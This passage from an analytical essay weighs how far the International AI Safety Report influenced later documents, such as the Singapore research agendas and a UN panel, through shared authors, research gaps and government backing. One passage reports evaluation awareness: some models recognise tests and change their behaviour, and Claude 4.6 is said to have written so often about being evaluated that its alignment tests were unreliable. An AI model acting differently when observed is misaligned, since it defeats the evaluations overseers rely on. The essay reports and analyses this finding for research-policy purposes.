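| Citing document | People counted | Also interim report authors |
|---|---|---|
| *Science* article, 2025 | 20 authors | 7 |
| Song and colleagues | 12 planners and writing coordinators | 6 |
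| *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* | 21 steering committee members and writing coordinators | 8 |
| Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | 40 members | 3 |

The seven in the first row are Bommasani, Yejin Choi, Percy Liang, Arvind Narayanan, Alondra Nelson, Dawn Song and Gaël Varoquaux. The article also thanks Bengio for helpful discussion. The three on the UN panel are Bengio, Hoda Heidari and Teresa Ludermir.

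These are minimum figures, since later editions had other contributors. For example, the author list of the first full edition, which the UK government published, includes B. Ravindran, and Balaraman Ravindran sits on the UN panel. If they are the same person, the count would be four out of 40.

The overlap is closest among the writers. Sören Mindermann and Stephen Casper coordinated the writing in Singapore in 2025 and were two of the three lead writers in 2026. Both had worked on the interim report, and the 2025 document lists the International AI Safety Report as one of Mindermann's affiliations.

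When people cite a report they helped write, the citation is weaker evidence that others found it useful. But the report has had more than 100 contributors at a time, many of them prominent, so any large group of AI safety experts would probably include a few of them. A fair test would compare these figures with the overlap in similar documents that don't cite the report. If the overlap were just as high there, shared authors wouldn't explain the citations.

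The UN panel is the most independent of the four by this measure, but a head count doesn't measure influence, and one of the panel's three interim authors is its co-chair.

### Did the report cause any research?

The 2026 Singapore agenda cites the report most directly on evaluation awareness, where it calls for research on a gap the report identifies. It cites the 2026 edition for the finding that some models recognise tests and change their behaviour, and says future evaluations must account for this. It suggests removing clues that give a test away and watching for suspicious behaviour during the test.

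But the same passage gives other reasons. Apollo Research tested Claude 4.6 and found that it wrote so often about being evaluated that the tests could not provide reliable evidence of its alignment. The agenda also cites separate studies of the problem, which alone would have given researchers enough reason to ask for better tests. The UN panel also describes evaluation awareness, but cites a 2025 study instead of the report. The report may have persuaded some participants in Singapore that the problem was important, but they could easily have reached that view without it.

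The case is weaker for the difference between test results and real use. Both Singapore documents say that benchmarks fail to capture real-world conditions, and cite other research in support, including a 2021 paper by Raji and colleagues, published two years before the summit that commissioned the report. Deborah Raji later became one of the interim report's writers, so the report and the Singapore agenda may have drawn the idea from the same source.

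The third gap is how much AI helps people misuse biology. Bengio and colleagues wanted larger studies, and the 2026 Singapore agenda calls for research on uplift. It explains the urgency by pointing to AI developers that can no longer rule out a high level of risk and others that may soon release similar models with open weights, without mentioning the report. The largest public uplift trial can't have been a response to the 2026 edition, because its participants were in the laboratory in the summer of 2025.

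The report most clearly influenced how these documents organise and name problems. Song and colleagues say they took their structure from it, and the UN panel took the term "evidence dilemma". There is no comparable evidence, for any of the three gaps, that the report started a piece of research.

A later change to the agenda could have been a response to the report, to a rise in incidents, or to both. In 2025, societal resilience was one subsection of the Singapore document. In 2026 it became one of four main parts, a few months after Bengio and colleagues had reported how little concrete evidence there was on most resilience measures. The timing is consistent with the report having had an influence, and Bengio, Mindermann and Casper worked on the agenda both times. However, the reason given in the agenda is that incidents of misuse and malfunction had become more common.

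A comparison over time would be a stronger test. Suppose researchers publish 20 papers a year on a gap before the report lists it and 40 a year afterwards. If papers on a similar but unlisted gap rise from 20 to 35 a year over the same period, most of the increase for the listed gap would probably have happened anyway, and the report might account for about five papers a year. Even five could be too high, because the report's writers are more likely to list subjects that are already attracting attention.

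Funders could easily provide better evidence of the report's influence than hundreds of citations do. In a research call, they could say which gap from the report it addresses and what they would have funded otherwise.

### Governments at a distance

Descriptions of the report's backing can make government support seem to have fallen more than it has. Song and colleagues wrote that 33 governments backed the 2025 edition, while the 2026 agenda gives 29 for the next edition. The earlier figure probably includes the UN, the OECD and the EU, which nominated panel members alongside 30 countries. Bengio and colleagues count 29 countries in 2026 and list the three organisations separately, so the number of countries fell only from 30 to 29.

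The United States had a nominee in 2025 but has none in the 2026 edition. The 2026 Singapore agenda also apparently has no contributors from an American federal agency, though it includes people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and officials from Britain, India, Japan, South Korea and the EU.

The *Science* article recommends that the Trump administration use the Foundations for Evidence-Based Policymaking Act, which Trump signed in 2019 and which requires federal agencies to produce plans for gathering evidence. Officials could apply this law to the research gaps the report identifies even if they did not want to engage with an international safety report.

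The UN panel describes the work of other expert groups as valuable but "limited by geographical mandate, sectoral perspective or lack of continuity". It doesn't name the International AI Safety Report in that passage, and not all of the criticism fits a series that has published five texts in under two years. But the series still has only an interim host for its secretariat, while the panel is a standing UN body with a mandate to report regularly. If governments come to treat the panel as their main source on AI, they may learn of the research gaps the report identifies mostly through references in the panel's work.
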